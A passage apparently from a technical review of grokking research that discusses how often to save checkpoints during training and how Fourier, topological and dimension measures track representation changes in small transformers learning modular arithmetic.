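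Disk write speed can also be a limit. In *Topological Signatures of Grokking*, a run of 60,000 steps took 8–10 minutes on a laptop, or 100–125 steps per second. At that pace, saving 0.9 MB of weights at every step means writing about 100 MB per second, which is near the limit of a mechanical hard disk but easy for a solid-state drive. Saving the full MLP activations would mean writing about 3 GB per second and would slow training on many machines.

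### Making the run repeatable

Setting a random seed fixes the initial weights, the split between training and test data, and the order of the batches, but the results of the arithmetic may still vary from run to run. Graphics cards add many numbers in parallel, and the order of the additions can change between runs. Because of rounding, a different order can give a different result. In float32, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, but (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. Even a tiny rounding difference can grow over thousands of steps.

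Truong therefore forced the software to use only deterministic operations, then checked that this worked. He took three checkpoints, from early, middle and late training, and continued each one twice with the same seed. The two continuations had to match bit for bit in their weights, optimizer state and outputs. Matching accuracy wasn't enough, because two runs that have drifted apart can still round to the same accuracy. He also checked that a restored network never shared memory with its checkpoint, because if it did, further training could silently overwrite the checkpoint.

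Replaying part of a run from a checkpoint also requires using the same batches in the same order. From each of 114 checkpoints, Truong tripled the weight decay for 200 steps and measured the effect on test loss compared with an undisturbed run. He repeated this three times per checkpoint with different batches. After 500 steps, differences between checkpoints accounted for 93% of the variance in the effect, and differences between repeats accounted for the rest. After 2,000 steps, the checkpoints' share had dropped to 53%. Networks trained on the whole training set at every step avoid this problem because they have no batch order to reproduce.

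Training runs can be repeated exactly on a fixed machine. Honarvar retrained small transformers for 10,000 steps and reproduced every loss and every saved weight exactly. He doesn't claim that this would hold on different hardware, and a researcher who upgrades a graphics card or a software library may be unable to repeat old runs exactly.

### The cost of analysis

For slow measurements, analysis time is a bigger problem than disk space. Analyzing each of the laptop runs mentioned above with persistent homology, a method for finding loops in a cloud of points, took about 2 minutes. If that covered all 120 checkpoints, each took about one second, and analyzing all 60,000 steps would take about 17 hours, compared with less than 10 minutes for the training itself. Estimating the local dimension of the representations took about 6 minutes per run, which scales up to about 50 hours on the same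 assumption.

These estimates assume that analysis time is proportional to the number of checkpoints, and they may be too low. *Topological Signatures of Grokking* describes the homology analysis as covering "selected checkpoints", and if there were only 30 of them, analyzing every step would take 67 hours. The paper's 45 transformer training runs cover three values of p, three training fractions and five seeds. Analyzing them one after another, at 17 hours each, would take about a month.

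Some analyses scale much worse, such as comparing every checkpoint with every other, which requires about 12,700 comparisons for 160 checkpoints but 800 million for 40,000 steps. A researcher might therefore save every step but run the slow measurements on only a few hundred of them. This is much better than saving only a few hundred, because the researcher can later measure more steps in any interval that looks suspicious.

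### Online summaries

The smallest dense record is a list of numbers that the program computes at every step before discarding the weights. Twenty numbers per step for 40,000 steps take up 3.2 MB. This works well for finding short events, but it covers only the chosen measures, and those may add less information than they seem to.

Truong computed fifteen general measures for each of 216 checkpoints, covering the singular values of the weights, the shape of the representations and the geometry of the gradients. He then tested how well three curves that researchers usually log (weight norm, training loss and test loss) could predict these measures. The median R² was about 0.9 in each of the three groups, where 1 would be perfect prediction. The three curves therefore already contained most of the information in the fifteen measures, although the unexplained part had some structure.

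Similar summaries also don't guarantee similar networks. Truong used the fifteen measures to match checkpoints from different runs that would respond alike to the temporary increase in weight decay. Adding them to the three ordinary curves improved the matches by 16%. But partly scrambled versions of the measures did at least as well in 30% of trials, so the improvement could easily be an artefact. He tested only one task and one architecture, but the result is a reason to save some weights alongside the summaries.

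### Finer grids and rolling buffers

Another option is to save more often when the network is changing quickly. Honarvar's Pythia schedule starts with steps 0, 4, 8 and 16, keeps doubling up to step 512, and ends with checkpoints 3,000 or 4,000 steps apart. Schedules like this suit networks that change most at the start. In grokking, they can leave a gap around the step where the network generalizes. If a run generalizes at step 10,000, for example, a schedule that kept doubling would have no checkpoint between steps 8,192 and 16,384.

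Recording at even intervals creates the opposite problem. Every transformer in Mehendale and Chopra's study had memorized its training data by step 250, so the entire memorization phase falls within their first recording interval.

A rolling buffer removes some of the guesswork by keeping the last 1,000 states in memory and writing them to disk when an event such as a spike in the loss occurs. This preserves the lead-up as well as the event itself, and takes 0.9 GB of memory for the network above. *Grokfast* (Lee, Kang and colleagues, 2024) kept the last 100 gradients in a similar queue for another purpose, and each training step took 2.4 times as long. However, it also averaged the queue at every step, which a recorder wouldn't need to do.

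Both methods fail when the network changes without a visible sign. In the runs of Kumar and Sankaranarayanan described earlier, the hidden activations reorganized while the training loss was nearly flat, so a buffer that waited for the loss to change would have saved nothing.

### Scan, then replay

If a run is exactly repeatable, the researcher can wait until it ends to decide what to save. Truong trained each network for 30,000 steps and saved no weights. Every 100 steps, the program logged the training loss, the training and test accuracy, the weight norm and a hash of the network, which is a short fingerprint that almost certainly changes if even one bit of the data does.

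After this scan, Truong used a fixed rule to choose which steps to save. The rule divided the steps before test accuracy first reached 95% into nine groups by weight norm and training loss, and took at most one step per group from each run. Truong then retrained every network from its seed and saved the weights at the chosen steps. At each of these steps, the program compared the hash, training loss and weight norm with those from the scan, and aborted the run if anything differed. This produced 145 checkpoints across 20 runs.

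The scan also shows why the rule uses the *first* time test accuracy reaches 95%. After that, test accuracy was below 95% at 47 logged points. A rule based only on current accuracy would have labeled those points as coming before grokking.

Truong recovered about seven states per run, but the same method could recover every state in a stretch of training. Saving all 2,000 steps around a jump in accuracy would take 1.8 GB and one more training run. A researcher who saves the weights and optimizer state every 1,000 steps, which takes about 110 MB, can replay from the nearest earlier save instead of from the beginning. Any step is then at most 999 updates away.

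Replay stops working when the hardware or software changes enough to alter the rounding, and a failed hash doesn't show whether the difference is trivial or serious. More fundamentally, replay is useful only if the scan shows where to look. If a 16-step transient falls between two scan points and leaves no lasting trace, nobody will know to replay it. Scanning easily computed quantities at every step would reduce this risk, and the hash could still be computed every 100 steps.

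### Interpolating between checkpoints

When a run can't be repeated, a researcher may try to estimate the missing steps. Ding fits a cubic spline, a smooth curve that passes through every saved point, to the saved weights. He then estimates each missing update as the difference between the curve's values at t and t + 1.

To test this, Ding trained a language model with the Pythia-70M architecture for 20,000 steps and recorded the optimizer's state, so that the true alignment force was known. This force is the part of the growth in the weights' squared size that comes from the optimizer pushing them in the direction they already point. With checkpoints 250, 500 or 1,000 steps apart, the spline recovered 92–94% of the force, compared with 41–51% for a simple estimate from two checkpoints. The spline underestimated the force by 6–8% where the path curved sharply.

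The method is less accurate across long gaps. Ding also used the recovered forces to reconstruct the overall scale of the weights in the public Pythia-70M model, where some checkpoints are 20,000–43,000 steps apart. The error there grew to 15–24% and was larger across longer gaps.

The alignment force is unusually easy for a spline to recover because it depends on the average drift of many weights, which a smooth curve captures well. A recovery rate above 90% therefore doesn't show that the spline nearly restores the missing states. Suppose a weight's steps alternate between +3 and −1. A spline through widely spaced checkpoints shows a steady movement of +1 per step, which is the correct average. But the average squared step is 5, and the spline gives 1. The spline would also smooth away a slingshot or a short transient completely. Ding didn't test the method on representations or on grokking,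 so the 92–94% doesn't measure its accuracy on either.

### A test of spacing

A more direct way to check whether a record is dense enough is to remove some of the saved steps and see whether the results change. Honarvar did this with five small transformers trained for 100,000 steps, whose weights he had saved every 100 steps. The models had to find an earlier occurrence of the last symbol in a sequence and predict the symbol that followed it, a task called induction. The experiment used only 30 sequences and had no test set, so its results are not evidence about grokking itself.

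Honarvar applied a singular value decomposition to the weight changes between consecutive checkpoints to find directions in which many weights moved together. He ranked these directions by their effect on the network's outputs and kept the top five. He then repeated the analysis with only every second, fifth or tenth checkpoint and measured how much the new five directions overlapped with the original five. An overlap of 1 means the two sets span the same space. Two random sets of five would overlap by about 0.1 within the roughly 50 dimensions that the training path occupied in similar runs.

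| Steps between checkpoints | Overlap with the directions at 100 steps | Overlap of their effects on the outputs | R² of the output reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 0.979 |
| 200 | 0.850 | 0.830 | 0.989 |
| 500 | 0.743 | 0.595 | 0.998 |
| 1,000 | 0.527 | 0.431 | above 0.9999 |

The last column measures how well the five directions reproduce the combined effect of all the directions in the same record. This value never fell below 0.96 in any run, and it rose as the record became sparser, probably because a sparser record contains less detail to reconstruct. With 1,000 steps between checkpoints, the reconstruction was nearly perfect, even though the directions had only about half their overlap with the original ones. A good fit to the saved checkpoints is therefore poor evidence that the researcher has saved enough of them.

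At every spacing, a few directions accounted for most of the total effect. The number needed for 90% of it averaged 3 at a spacing of 100 steps and 2 at 1,000. However, which directions dominated depended on the spacing.

It is also unclear whether recording every 100 steps is often enough. The directions found at 200-step and 100-step intervals still had an overlap of only 0.850, so they might change again at 50 steps or at 1. Honarvar didn't analyze every step, although storing a full record of these 13,472-weight networks would take only 5.4 GB per run. By his formula, the decomposition would have needed roughly 1,350 times as many operations as at 100 steps, but the original job was small, so this seems feasible for at least one run.

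The same approach would suit grokking. A researcher could record one seed at every step, thin that record until the result of interest changes, and choose the interval for the other seeds accordingly. The first run might not include every kind of fast event that occurs in the others, but it would give a better basis for the interval than choosing a round number.

### How densely grokking studies have sampled

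Published grokking studies differ enormously in how much of a run they keep:

| Study | Steps between records | What the record contains | Length of run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | 1 | All 423,000 weights | Up to 300,000 steps |
| Kumar and Sankaranarayanan | 1, within a window | Training loss | Window of 7,500 steps |
| Truong | 100 | Training loss, accuracies, weight norm and hash | 30,000 steps |
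| *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* | 200 | Attention and feedforward weights | About 20,000 steps |
| Mehendale and Chopra (transformer) | 250 | Checkpoints | 25,000 steps |
| *Topological Signatures of Grokking* | 500 | Weights, optimizer state, losses and accuracies | 60,000 steps |
| *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* | Two chosen steps | Checkpoints | Up to 500,000 steps |

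*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* keeps only two checkpoints, the sparsest record in the table. Disk space didn't require this, since the network has about 74,500 weights and 1,000 checkpoints would have taken only 300 MB. The two checkpoints can also be very far apart. Training continues until validation accuracy has failed to improve for 50,000 steps, or until step 500,000, so the final checkpoint may come long after the network has generalized.

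None of these studies kept the hidden activations at every step. Lee and colleagues came closest, because the activations could be recomputed from their saved weights, but they used the record to plot the path of the weights. Thilak and colleagues compared hidden activations at consecutive steps but reduced each comparison to a single number. Records of activations at every step are at best rare, though one may exist, since papers often give logging intervals only in an appendix.

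## Following Fourier components through training

For modular addition, a researcher can log how strongly the embeddings encode the numbers at each frequency instead of saving the full weights. When p = 113, this reduces an embedding table of 14,464 entries to 56 values, and a log of all 40,000 steps is about 9 MB. Unlike the covariance matrix or the effective rank, the log distinguishes between circles that have the numbers in different orders.

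### One curve per frequency

The discrete Fourier transform measures how closely a list of values follows waves of different frequencies. To apply it to an embedding table, treat each column as a list running from the number 0 to the number p − 1. The coefficient for frequency k and its strength are

$$F_k=\sum_{a=0}^{p-1}e^{-2\pi i k a/p}\,E_a,\qquad \lVert F_k\rVert^2=\sum_j |F_{k,j}|^2$$

where $E_a$ is the embedding of a and j runs over the columns. The exponential combines a cosine and a sine. For each column, one can therefore weight the values by cos(2πka/p) and add them up, do the same with sin(2πka/p), and add the squares of the two totals. Frequencies k and p − k always have equal strength, which leaves (p − 1)/2 curves to plot against the training step.

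In a table for p = 5 with a single column, the numbers 0 to 4 might have the values 3, 1, −2, −2 and 0. The cosine weights for frequency 1 are 1, 0.309, −0.809, −0.809 and 0.309, which give a total of 6.545. The sine total is 0.951, so the strength is 6.545² + 0.951², or 43.7. At frequency 2, the totals are 0.955 and 0.588, and the strength is only 1.3. If the values 1,000 steps later are 3, −2, 0, 1 and −2, their variance hasn't changed, because the same five values now belong to different numbers. But the strengths have swapped to 1.3 and 43.7, so the two curves cross on the plot.

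High strength doesn't prove that the numbers form a circle. In this example they lie on a line, because the table has only one column. High strength also doesn't prove that the rest of the network uses the frequency. In Nanda and colleagues' main run, six frequencies were strong in the embeddings, but later layers made significant use of only five.

The network can also generalize without concentrating its embeddings on a few frequencies. Nanda and colleagues measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all frequencies are equally strong and approaches 1 when one dominates. The embeddings of various networks trained with weight decay had coefficients of 0.55–0.80. They also trained networks with dropout instead of weight decay, randomly switching off half the neurons at each training step. These networks reached over 99.95% test accuracy with coefficients of only 0.20–0.26.

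### Restricted and excluded loss

To find out when a network starts to use its frequencies, Nanda and colleagues measured how those frequencies affect its answers. They first applied a Fourier transform to the matrix that maps the trained network's MLP neurons to the logits. The frequencies with sizeable coefficients are the key frequencies, which in the main run were the five listed earlier. Nanda and colleagues then measured how much the network depended on those five at earlier points in training.

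For each candidate answer, the logits on all 12,769 pairs form a 113 × 113 table. A two-dimensional Fourier transform expresses this table as a sum of 12,769 waves in a and b. The angle-adding procedure uses only the cosine and sine of $w_k(a+b)$ for each key frequency. The trigonometric addition identities expand these into four products of a wave in a and a wave in b, so five key frequencies use 20 of the 12,769 waves.

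The *restricted loss* is the loss after setting everything except the constant term and these 20 waves to zero. It is low when the key frequencies are enough to give the right answers. The *excluded loss* is the loss after removing only the key frequencies, and Nanda and colleagues computed it on the training pairs. They expected memorized answers to be spread over all the waves, so removing a few would hardly affect them. But a network that adds angles would lose most of what it needs.

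Both measures require the logits for every pair, so computing them at every step would roughly double the cost of a run.

### Three phases under one jump

Nanda and colleagues divided the main run into three phases, followed by a stable period:

| Phase | Epochs | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0–1,400 | Falls | Stays high | Stays high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Rises | Starts to fall | Stays flat |
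| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Levels off | Keeps falling | Drops suddenly |

During memorization, the excluded loss falls along with the training loss, so the network is fitting its training pairs without the key frequencies. During circuit formation, the training loss is flat while the excluded loss rises, so the network still gets the training pairs right but depends more and more on the key frequencies. The training and test losses show almost none of this shift, which takes 8,000 epochs.

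Test performance stays poor in this period because the remains of the memorized solution still add errors to the logits on unseen pairs. When Nanda and colleagues kept only the key frequencies, accuracy was higher than with the full network. The sum of squared weights falls smoothly during circuit formation and sharply during cleanup, when the embeddings also concentrate on fewer frequencies. Nanda and colleagues infer that weight decay removes the memorized solution once the generalizing one works well, because adding angles achieves the same loss with smaller weights. The jump in test accuracy comes from this removal, after most of the generalizing circuit has formed.

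This is good evidence against Millidge's 2022 suggestion that training moves at random among networks that fit the data until it reaches one that generalizes. A random discovery wouldn't follow thousands of epochs of steady progress. Runs with four other seeds went through the same phases. All five runs had finished memorizing by about epoch 1,400, but the later phases came at different times. In a run without weight decay, the excluded loss never rose. The measures don't predict when the jump will happen, though, and Nanda and colleagues list this as an open problem.

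The paper doesn't state its checkpoint interval. Two public records of networks trained on the same task, 575-lab's *Grokking on modular addition* and *Grokking Modular Addition Transformer*, contain a checkpoint every 100 epochs. At that spacing, about 80 checkpoints would fall within circuit formation, enough to follow a slow change, but a temporary change lasting 16 steps would have only a 16% chance of appearing in a checkpoint. Early training would be harder to follow, since in 575-lab's run with p = 113, training accuracy passed 99% at epoch 136, between two checkpoints. The evidence for gradual change therefore applies to a scale of hundreds or thousands of steps.

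### Which frequencies survive

The key frequencies differ between seeds. Nanda and colleagues trained additional networks, one of which used frequencies 2, 9, 19 and 31, and another 40, 44 and 53. To see how training selects the key frequencies, a researcher has to follow those that disappear as well as those that remain.

In *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024) tracked the strength of all 29 frequencies through training at p = 59. Their network joins two 128-number embeddings and passes them through two hidden layers of 100 units. They trained it on 80% of the pairs with strong weight decay so that it would generalize quickly. The results are therefore more informative about competition between frequencies than about long delays before generalization. All frequencies started at similar strengths, but usually only three to five survived, and the rest soon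 decayed almost to zero.

A frequency's initial strength predicted its survival well but imperfectly. Ding and colleagues took ten random embedding tables and trained each 50 times, varying the other initial weights and the data. The correlation between a frequency's initial strength and its survival rate was 0.85. Initial strength also affects survival directly. When they made one frequency much stronger than the others at the start, it survived in nearly every run, and when they made it much weaker, it rarely did.

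Ding and colleagues also measured how much each frequency's strength changed over the first four steps, which requires a record of consecutive steps. Weight decay made every frequency shrink, but those that shrank less were more likely to survive. A linear classifier that used initial strength and early change predicted which frequencies would survive with 83.8% accuracy. If four out of 29 frequencies survive, always predicting that a frequency will disappear is right 86% of the time, so the classifier beats that baseline only if they tested it on a more balanced sample.

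Much of the selection happened early. The gradient reaching the embeddings peaked around step 100 and was close to zero after step 1,000, and from then on weight decay was the main influence on the strengths of the frequencies. Checkpoints every 500 steps would have given only three readings from this period, at steps 0, 500 and 1,000. Fewer frequencies survived as weight decay increased. Without weight decay, all of them survived and the network failed to generalize.

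A frequency can grow back during training even after it has been set to zero. Ding and colleagues took a network's initial embeddings, kept only the frequency that had ended up strongest in an earlier run, and set the others to zero. Some of these grew back during training, and the network finished with four circles. When they kept the two strongest frequencies, the network learned the task with just those two, but when they kept two random frequencies, it ended with at least three. A program that stops logging a frequency once it seems to have disappeared could therefore miss its return.

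He and colleagues explain the selection inside a single hidden neuron. After training, the neuron's input weights follow cos(wa + φ) and its output weights follow cos(wc + ψ) at the same frequency, with ψ = 2φ. The phase doubles because multiplying cos(wa + φ) by cos(wb + φ) produces a cos(w(a + b) + 2φ) term, and the output wave lines up with this term when c = a + b.

At the start, every neuron contains a mixture of all frequencies. He and colleagues prove that the frequency with the largest initial magnitude and phases closest to this relation grows exponentially faster than the others and comes to dominate the neuron. Their analysis uses gradient flow and mostly concerns neurons that square their input, although their experiments use ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. When the network trains on only part of the table, they describe grokking as three stages. In the first,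 the network memorizes while a disturbed version of this competition between frequencies takes place. In the next two, weight decay removes the residual noise and leaves a sparse set of Fourier features.

A frequency that loses out in one neuron can still survive in another. In the main experiment of He and colleagues, which used the full addition table for p = 23, all 11 frequencies survived because different neurons settled on different ones. Their proof therefore doesn't by itself explain why only three to five of the 29 frequencies survived in the networks of Ding and colleagues. The weight decay results from those networks suggest part of the answer, but the two set-ups also differ in width, architecture and training data.

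A plot of strengths leaves out phase, so it can't show which frequency in a neuron was best aligned. Recording the magnitude and phase of every frequency in the input and output weights of 512 neurons at p = 23 takes 22,528 numbers per step. The weights themselves take only slightly more, 23,552, so it makes more sense to save those.

### Features that change while the loss doesn't

A smoothed curve can hide small movements in the training loss, which appears flat during circuit formation. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan's update-by-update record is a stricter test of flatness because they fixed its window in advance. Across the 20 runs described earlier, the training loss varied by only 6.3–7.8% within that window.

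The features and the held-out accuracy can change while the training loss stays nearly constant. The loss is a cross-entropy, so it measures only the average log-probability that the network gives to the right answers on the training pairs. Networks that use different features, or respond differently to other pairs, can have the same loss.

Their measure of the features, the Fourier fraction, is the share of hidden activity that depends only on a + b. It includes every frequency, so it doesn't depend on which ones survive. To compute it, they replace each hidden unit's activation on every pair with the average over all pairs that have the same sum, and subtract the unit's overall mean. They then add up the squares and divide by the total squared variation of the activations.

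The rise from 2% to 12% in these runs may seem small, but even an ideal network can have a value well below 100%. Suppose a unit squares the sum of two equal waves:

$$(\cos wa+\cos wb)^2=1+\tfrac12\cos 2wa+\tfrac12\cos 2wb+\cos w(a+b)+\cos w(a-b)$$

The average squares of the four varying terms are 1/8, 1/8, 1/2 and 1/2. The term in a + b therefore accounts for 0.5 of the total 1.25, or 40%. The ReLU networks in the experiment may have a different maximum, but 40% is a more useful comparison than 100%.

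Kumar and Sankaranarayanan also prove that features can change while the loss stays flat. In one theorem, for primes of at least 101 and wide enough networks, the training loss stays within 0.0201 of the loss for a uniform guess. The network still gets every training pair right, while held-out accuracy rises from zero to one and the Fourier fraction increases by almost 0.1. Another theorem gives a similar result at an arbitrarily low training loss. Both start from specially constructed weights, and neither shows that training from ordinary random weights gets there. The experiments show that the training loss can be a poor guide to how representations change, but they use the fixed-length optimizer steps mentioned earlier, so they don't show how often this happens with AdamW.

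### Circles in the output weights

A run can also form circles that never appear in the embedding table. In the unreviewed blog post *Inside the grokked manifold of mod-97 division*, Yudin trained a two-block transformer of width 384 on half of the division table. Test accuracy stayed near 1% for about 660 steps, then rose from 50% to 95% in roughly 150 steps. It went from 45% to 55% in 16 steps. Most of the figures come from one seed, with checks on five.

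To find circles in division, Yudin first reordered the numbers. Every number from 1 to 96 is a power of some fixed number g modulo 97, and dividing two powers subtracts their exponents. For example, modulo 5 with g = 2, exponents 0 to 3 give 1, 2, 4, 3. To divide 3 by 4, subtract exponent 2 from exponent 3 to get exponent 1, so the answer is 2.

With the numbers arranged in exponent order, circles formed in the output weights, the activations of a feedforward layer and the network's final internal state, but the embedding table stayed close to its random starting point. An argument by Ding and colleagues about random embeddings may explain this. When a table has at least as many columns as there are numbers to embed, a linear map can almost always extract a perfect circle of any frequency from it. This table had 384 columns for 97 numbers, so later layers could form the circles without any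 change to the embeddings.

The short run may also have mattered. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1, AdamW shrinks an unused weight by 0.1% per step. After 1,500 steps, the maximum length of Yudin's runs, 22% of the original weight would remain. Nanda and colleagues used the same settings but trained for 40,000 steps, long enough for unused frequencies to vanish. Continuing Yudin's run would test this explanation.

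The post describes the observation as "every single step", but its main panel compares five locations in the network at only ten checkpoints. If these cover 1,500 steps evenly, they are about 170 steps apart, and the chance that one falls in the 16-step band is about 10%. Yudin must have logged accuracy more often, because a regular log can produce a gap of 16 steps only if its interval is 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16. Yudin may have recorded the representations at a different interval, which the post doesn't give. The code in the published notebooks should show it. Until someone checks, the claim that circles in different parts of the network finish forming at the same time may be accurate only to within about 170 steps.

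The evidence that the finished network uses the circles is better. When Yudin rotated its final internal state along them to change the answer by a chosen amount, the network gave the intended answer 96.7% of the time. Moving the state in a straight line worked only about half the time. These tests used the trained network, so they don't show when the circles began to affect its answers.

### Measures chosen with hindsight

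Nanda and colleagues chose their five frequencies from the final network, and Yudin's panel shows every location at frequency 11. Such measures track progress towards the final solution. Suppose frequency 20 has a strength of 60 at step 3,000 and frequency 35 has a strength of 40, but by step 10,000 they have strengths of 0 and 100. A researcher who plots only frequency 35 would see steady growth and miss that it replaced frequency 20. The restricted loss would be just as misleading, because calculating it would remove frequency 20 as noise even while the network depended on it.

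Choosing frequencies by their final strength can also create the appearance of steady growth. If 56 quantities follow random walks and a researcher picks the five that finish highest, those five will on average have climbed steadily from the start. This selection effect can't explain the main result of Nanda and colleagues, because removing 20 out of 12,769 waves would barely affect a network that didn't use them. It is a more serious problem for plots that show only how strong each frequency is.

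Tracking every frequency removes both problems. Nanda and colleagues report broadly similar curves from a version of the excluded loss that removes each of the 56 frequencies in turn and takes the largest result. This makes it less likely that a discarded frequency mattered much in their runs. But a maximum follows only the most important frequency at each step, so a weaker one could grow and shrink unnoticed. Keeping all 56 curves would be better. In the run that Ding and colleagues plot, the losing frequencies quickly fell towards zero, which also suggests that choosing frequencies in hindsight would have hidden little in that run.

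Even with all 56 curves, a researcher has to know which waves to look for. If a network arranges the numbers in a perfect circle in exponent order, with the unused number 0 at the centre, a classical result on Gauss sums implies that every nonzero frequency in ordinary order has exactly the same strength. The usual plot for modular addition would therefore be flat for a network that had solved division perfectly. The lines and tangled curves that Zhong and colleagues found in some networks would also spread over several frequencies, and the plot wouldn't show that those frequencies belonged to one structure. A temporary solution that nobody has described yet could look like noise in every curve, however often the researcher measured it.

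## Following shape and dimension through training

Researchers can also measure a representation without choosing any waves in advance. They can treat the vectors as a cloud of points and look for loops in it or estimate its dimension. They can also test how easily a flat boundary separates inputs with different answers. These measures can detect structure that a Fourier plot would spread over many frequencies, but each misses other properties of the representation.

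### Finding loops with persistent homology

Persistent homology records the loops that appear in a cloud of points as a distance threshold grows. For example, the twelve hours of a clock can be drawn as points on a circle of radius 1, with a small ball around each. When the balls reach a radius of 0.26, neighbours touch and the balls form a ring with a hole in the middle. As they grow further, the hole shrinks and then fills in. A hole that survives a wide range of radii reflects the overall arrangement of the points, while accidental gaps between a few points fill in almost as soon as they appear.

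Software usually applies a simpler rule, the Vietoris–Rips construction, which needs only the distances between pairs of points. It joins two points when they are at most ε apart and fills in a triangle once all three sides are present. On the clock, neighbouring points are 0.52 apart, so the loop appears at ε = 0.52. It fills in at ε = 1.73, when 12, 4 and 8 o'clock join into a triangle around the centre. The difference, 1.21, is the loop's persistence.

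At each checkpoint, researchers typically compute the persistence of the longest-lived loop and the total persistence of all loops. They do the same for connected pieces. Every point starts as its own piece and the pieces merge as ε grows, so their total persistence falls when points move closer to their neighbours.

The method does not depend on which number is at which position, so it can find the circle in a division network without reordering the numbers.

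However, using several circles at once can hide the loop. In the five-number example, neighbours on the circle of frequency 1 are 1.18 apart and all other pairs are 1.90 apart, so the loop has a persistence of 0.73. If the embedding also uses the circle of frequency 2 at the same size, pairs that are close on one circle are far apart on the other, and every distance becomes √5. All the edges and triangles appear together at ε = 2.24, so no loop forms. A network that has grokked with several circles can therefore have a much less persistent loop than one that uses a single circle.

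### Loops in grokking runs

In *Topological Signatures of Grokking*, Tang and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer and an MLP with three hidden layers on addition modulo 113, 149 and 197, using 20%, 25% or 30% of the pairs. They centred and normalized each point cloud before measuring it.

In the transformer with p = 197, the longest loop in the embeddings had a persistence of about 0.08 throughout memorization. It rose sharply as the network generalized and settled at 0.20–0.25. Networks trained on 30% of the pairs generalized around step 15,000–20,000. Those trained on 20% generalized around step 35,000–45,000, and their loops also grew later. The smaller primes gave the same pattern. In the MLP with p = 197, persistence rose to 0.29–0.35 in the embeddings and 0.4–0.5 in the third hidden layer.

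Total persistence is harder to interpret. In the transformer, it started at about 20. No loop then lasted much longer than 0.08, so that total must have come from roughly 250 or more small loops. The total later rose to 30–50, but the longest loop made up less than 1% of it, so almost all of the increase came from other loops. In the third layer of the MLP with p = 149, the total fell from about 15 to 8–10 while the longest loop grew.

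As a control, Tang and colleagues shuffled some of the training labels, so that the network had to memorize wrong answers. The transformer still grokked with up to 10% of the labels shuffled, but with 20% or more it failed to generalize within 60,000 steps. The researchers compared the loops with test accuracy using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two quantities put the checkpoints in the same order. For the longest loop in the embeddings, the correlation averaged 0.69–0.80 at the shuffling levels where the network grokked, and 0.08 with 20% shuffled.

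That drop is weaker evidence than it seems, because test accuracy barely moved in the runs that failed, leaving little variation for the loops to correlate with. The loop curves are more convincing, because the rise in persistence faded as the share of shuffled labels grew. Long training and memorization therefore weren't enough to produce the rise.

The result also depends on the layer. In the transformer's second layer, with correct labels, the longest loop had an average correlation of −0.23 with test accuracy, while total persistence had a correlation of 0.80. In the MLP, the correlations were more consistent in the deeper layers than in the embeddings.

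Tang and colleagues also tried MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images, with a published recipe that delays generalization by enlarging the initial weights. The longest loop grew slowly and noisily, total persistence peaked around steps 25,000–50,000 and then declined, and no dominant loop emerged. This fits the idea that the loop in modular addition comes from that task's cyclic structure. It also means a flat curve for the longest loop on other tasks is no evidence that the representation has stopped changing.

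### A lag of two checkpoints

To compare timing, Tang and colleagues calculated how much test accuracy and the topological measures changed between consecutive checkpoints. They shifted one series against the other to find the best match. In the transformer, accuracy changed about 1,000 steps before the total persistence of connected pieces. In the MLP, the best match was near zero lag.

With a checkpoint every 500 steps, a measured lag of 1,000 steps between a single pair of sharp events could be a true lag of anywhere from 501 to 1,499 steps, and a measured lag of zero could be a true lag of anything under 500 in either direction. The two architectures could therefore differ by far less than 1,000 steps. However, the transformer's lag appeared at several levels of label shuffling, which makes it less likely to be purely an effect of checkpoint spacing.

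Tang and colleagues suggest that the transformer first finds a correct mapping from inputs to answers and then reorganizes its representation. But accuracy stops rising once the answers are right, while the points can keep drawing together. The best match can therefore come later even if the points began drawing together at the same step as accuracy began to rise, or earlier. The order may also depend on the measure, since *How to Tame Grokking* (2026) reports that a collapse in dimensionality consistently preceded generalization.

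### Estimating dimension from two neighbours

The intrinsic dimension of a cloud is the number of independent directions in which a point can move without leaving it. A circle has an intrinsic dimension of 1 because a point on it can only move along the curve. Its effective rank is 2 because the circle spans a plane.

A common estimator called TwoNN uses only the distances from each point to its nearest neighbour, $r_1$, and its second nearest, $r_2$. Suppose the points spread evenly through d dimensions. The nearest neighbour is then equally likely to be anywhere in the ball of radius $r_2$. A ball x times smaller has $x^{-d}$ of the volume, so the ratio $\mu=r_2/r_1$ exceeds x with probability $x^{-d}$. On a line, the second neighbour is more than twice as far away as the first for half the points. On a plane this is true for a quarter of them, and in 20 dimensions for about one in a million.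 Solving for d gives

$$d=-\frac{\ln(1-F(\mu))}{\ln \mu}$$

where F(μ) is the share of points with a ratio of at most μ. In practice, researchers fit a line to the ratios of all the points.

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues applied this estimator to grokking in *Relating Regularization and Generalization through the Intrinsic Dimension of Activations* (2022). They trained 16 two-layer transformers on division modulo 97 for 40,000 steps, with different training fractions and amounts of weight decay. The dimension of the last layer's activations dropped suddenly when validation accuracy rose. In runs with less training data, which grokked later, the dimension first spiked as grokking began, then fell below its earlier plateau.

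The lowest dimension averaged 8.5 in the runs that grokked and 16.2 in those that didn't. Part of this gap may come from training settings such as weight decay. Stronger weight decay makes grokking happen sooner, and Brown and colleagues also found that it lowered the dimension in image classifiers.

In *Less is More*, Ruppik, von Rohrscheidt and colleagues (2025) estimated dimension locally, applying TwoNN to the 64 nearest neighbours of each point and averaging the results. This suits point clouds whose dimension varies from place to place. They trained a small transformer on addition modulo 197, using five seeds for each of seven training fractions, and measured the dimension on the training data alone. The dimension rose over the first few thousand steps, then dropped in the runs that grokked. When trained on 10% or 15% of the pairs, the network didn't generalize, and the dimension stayed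 mostly flat after its initial rise.

Ruppik and colleagues say the drop predicts grokking, but they also report that it occurs when validation accuracy starts to rise, even in individual seeds. The drop is useful because it can reveal generalization without held-out answers, but there is less evidence that it gives advance warning.

Tang and colleagues found the same pattern on held-out pairs, with local dimension in their transformer climbing to 20–25 during memorization and falling to about 5 as the network generalized. A dimension of 5 is compatible with circles, because numbers that sit on several circles at once can look like a shape with one dimension per circle.

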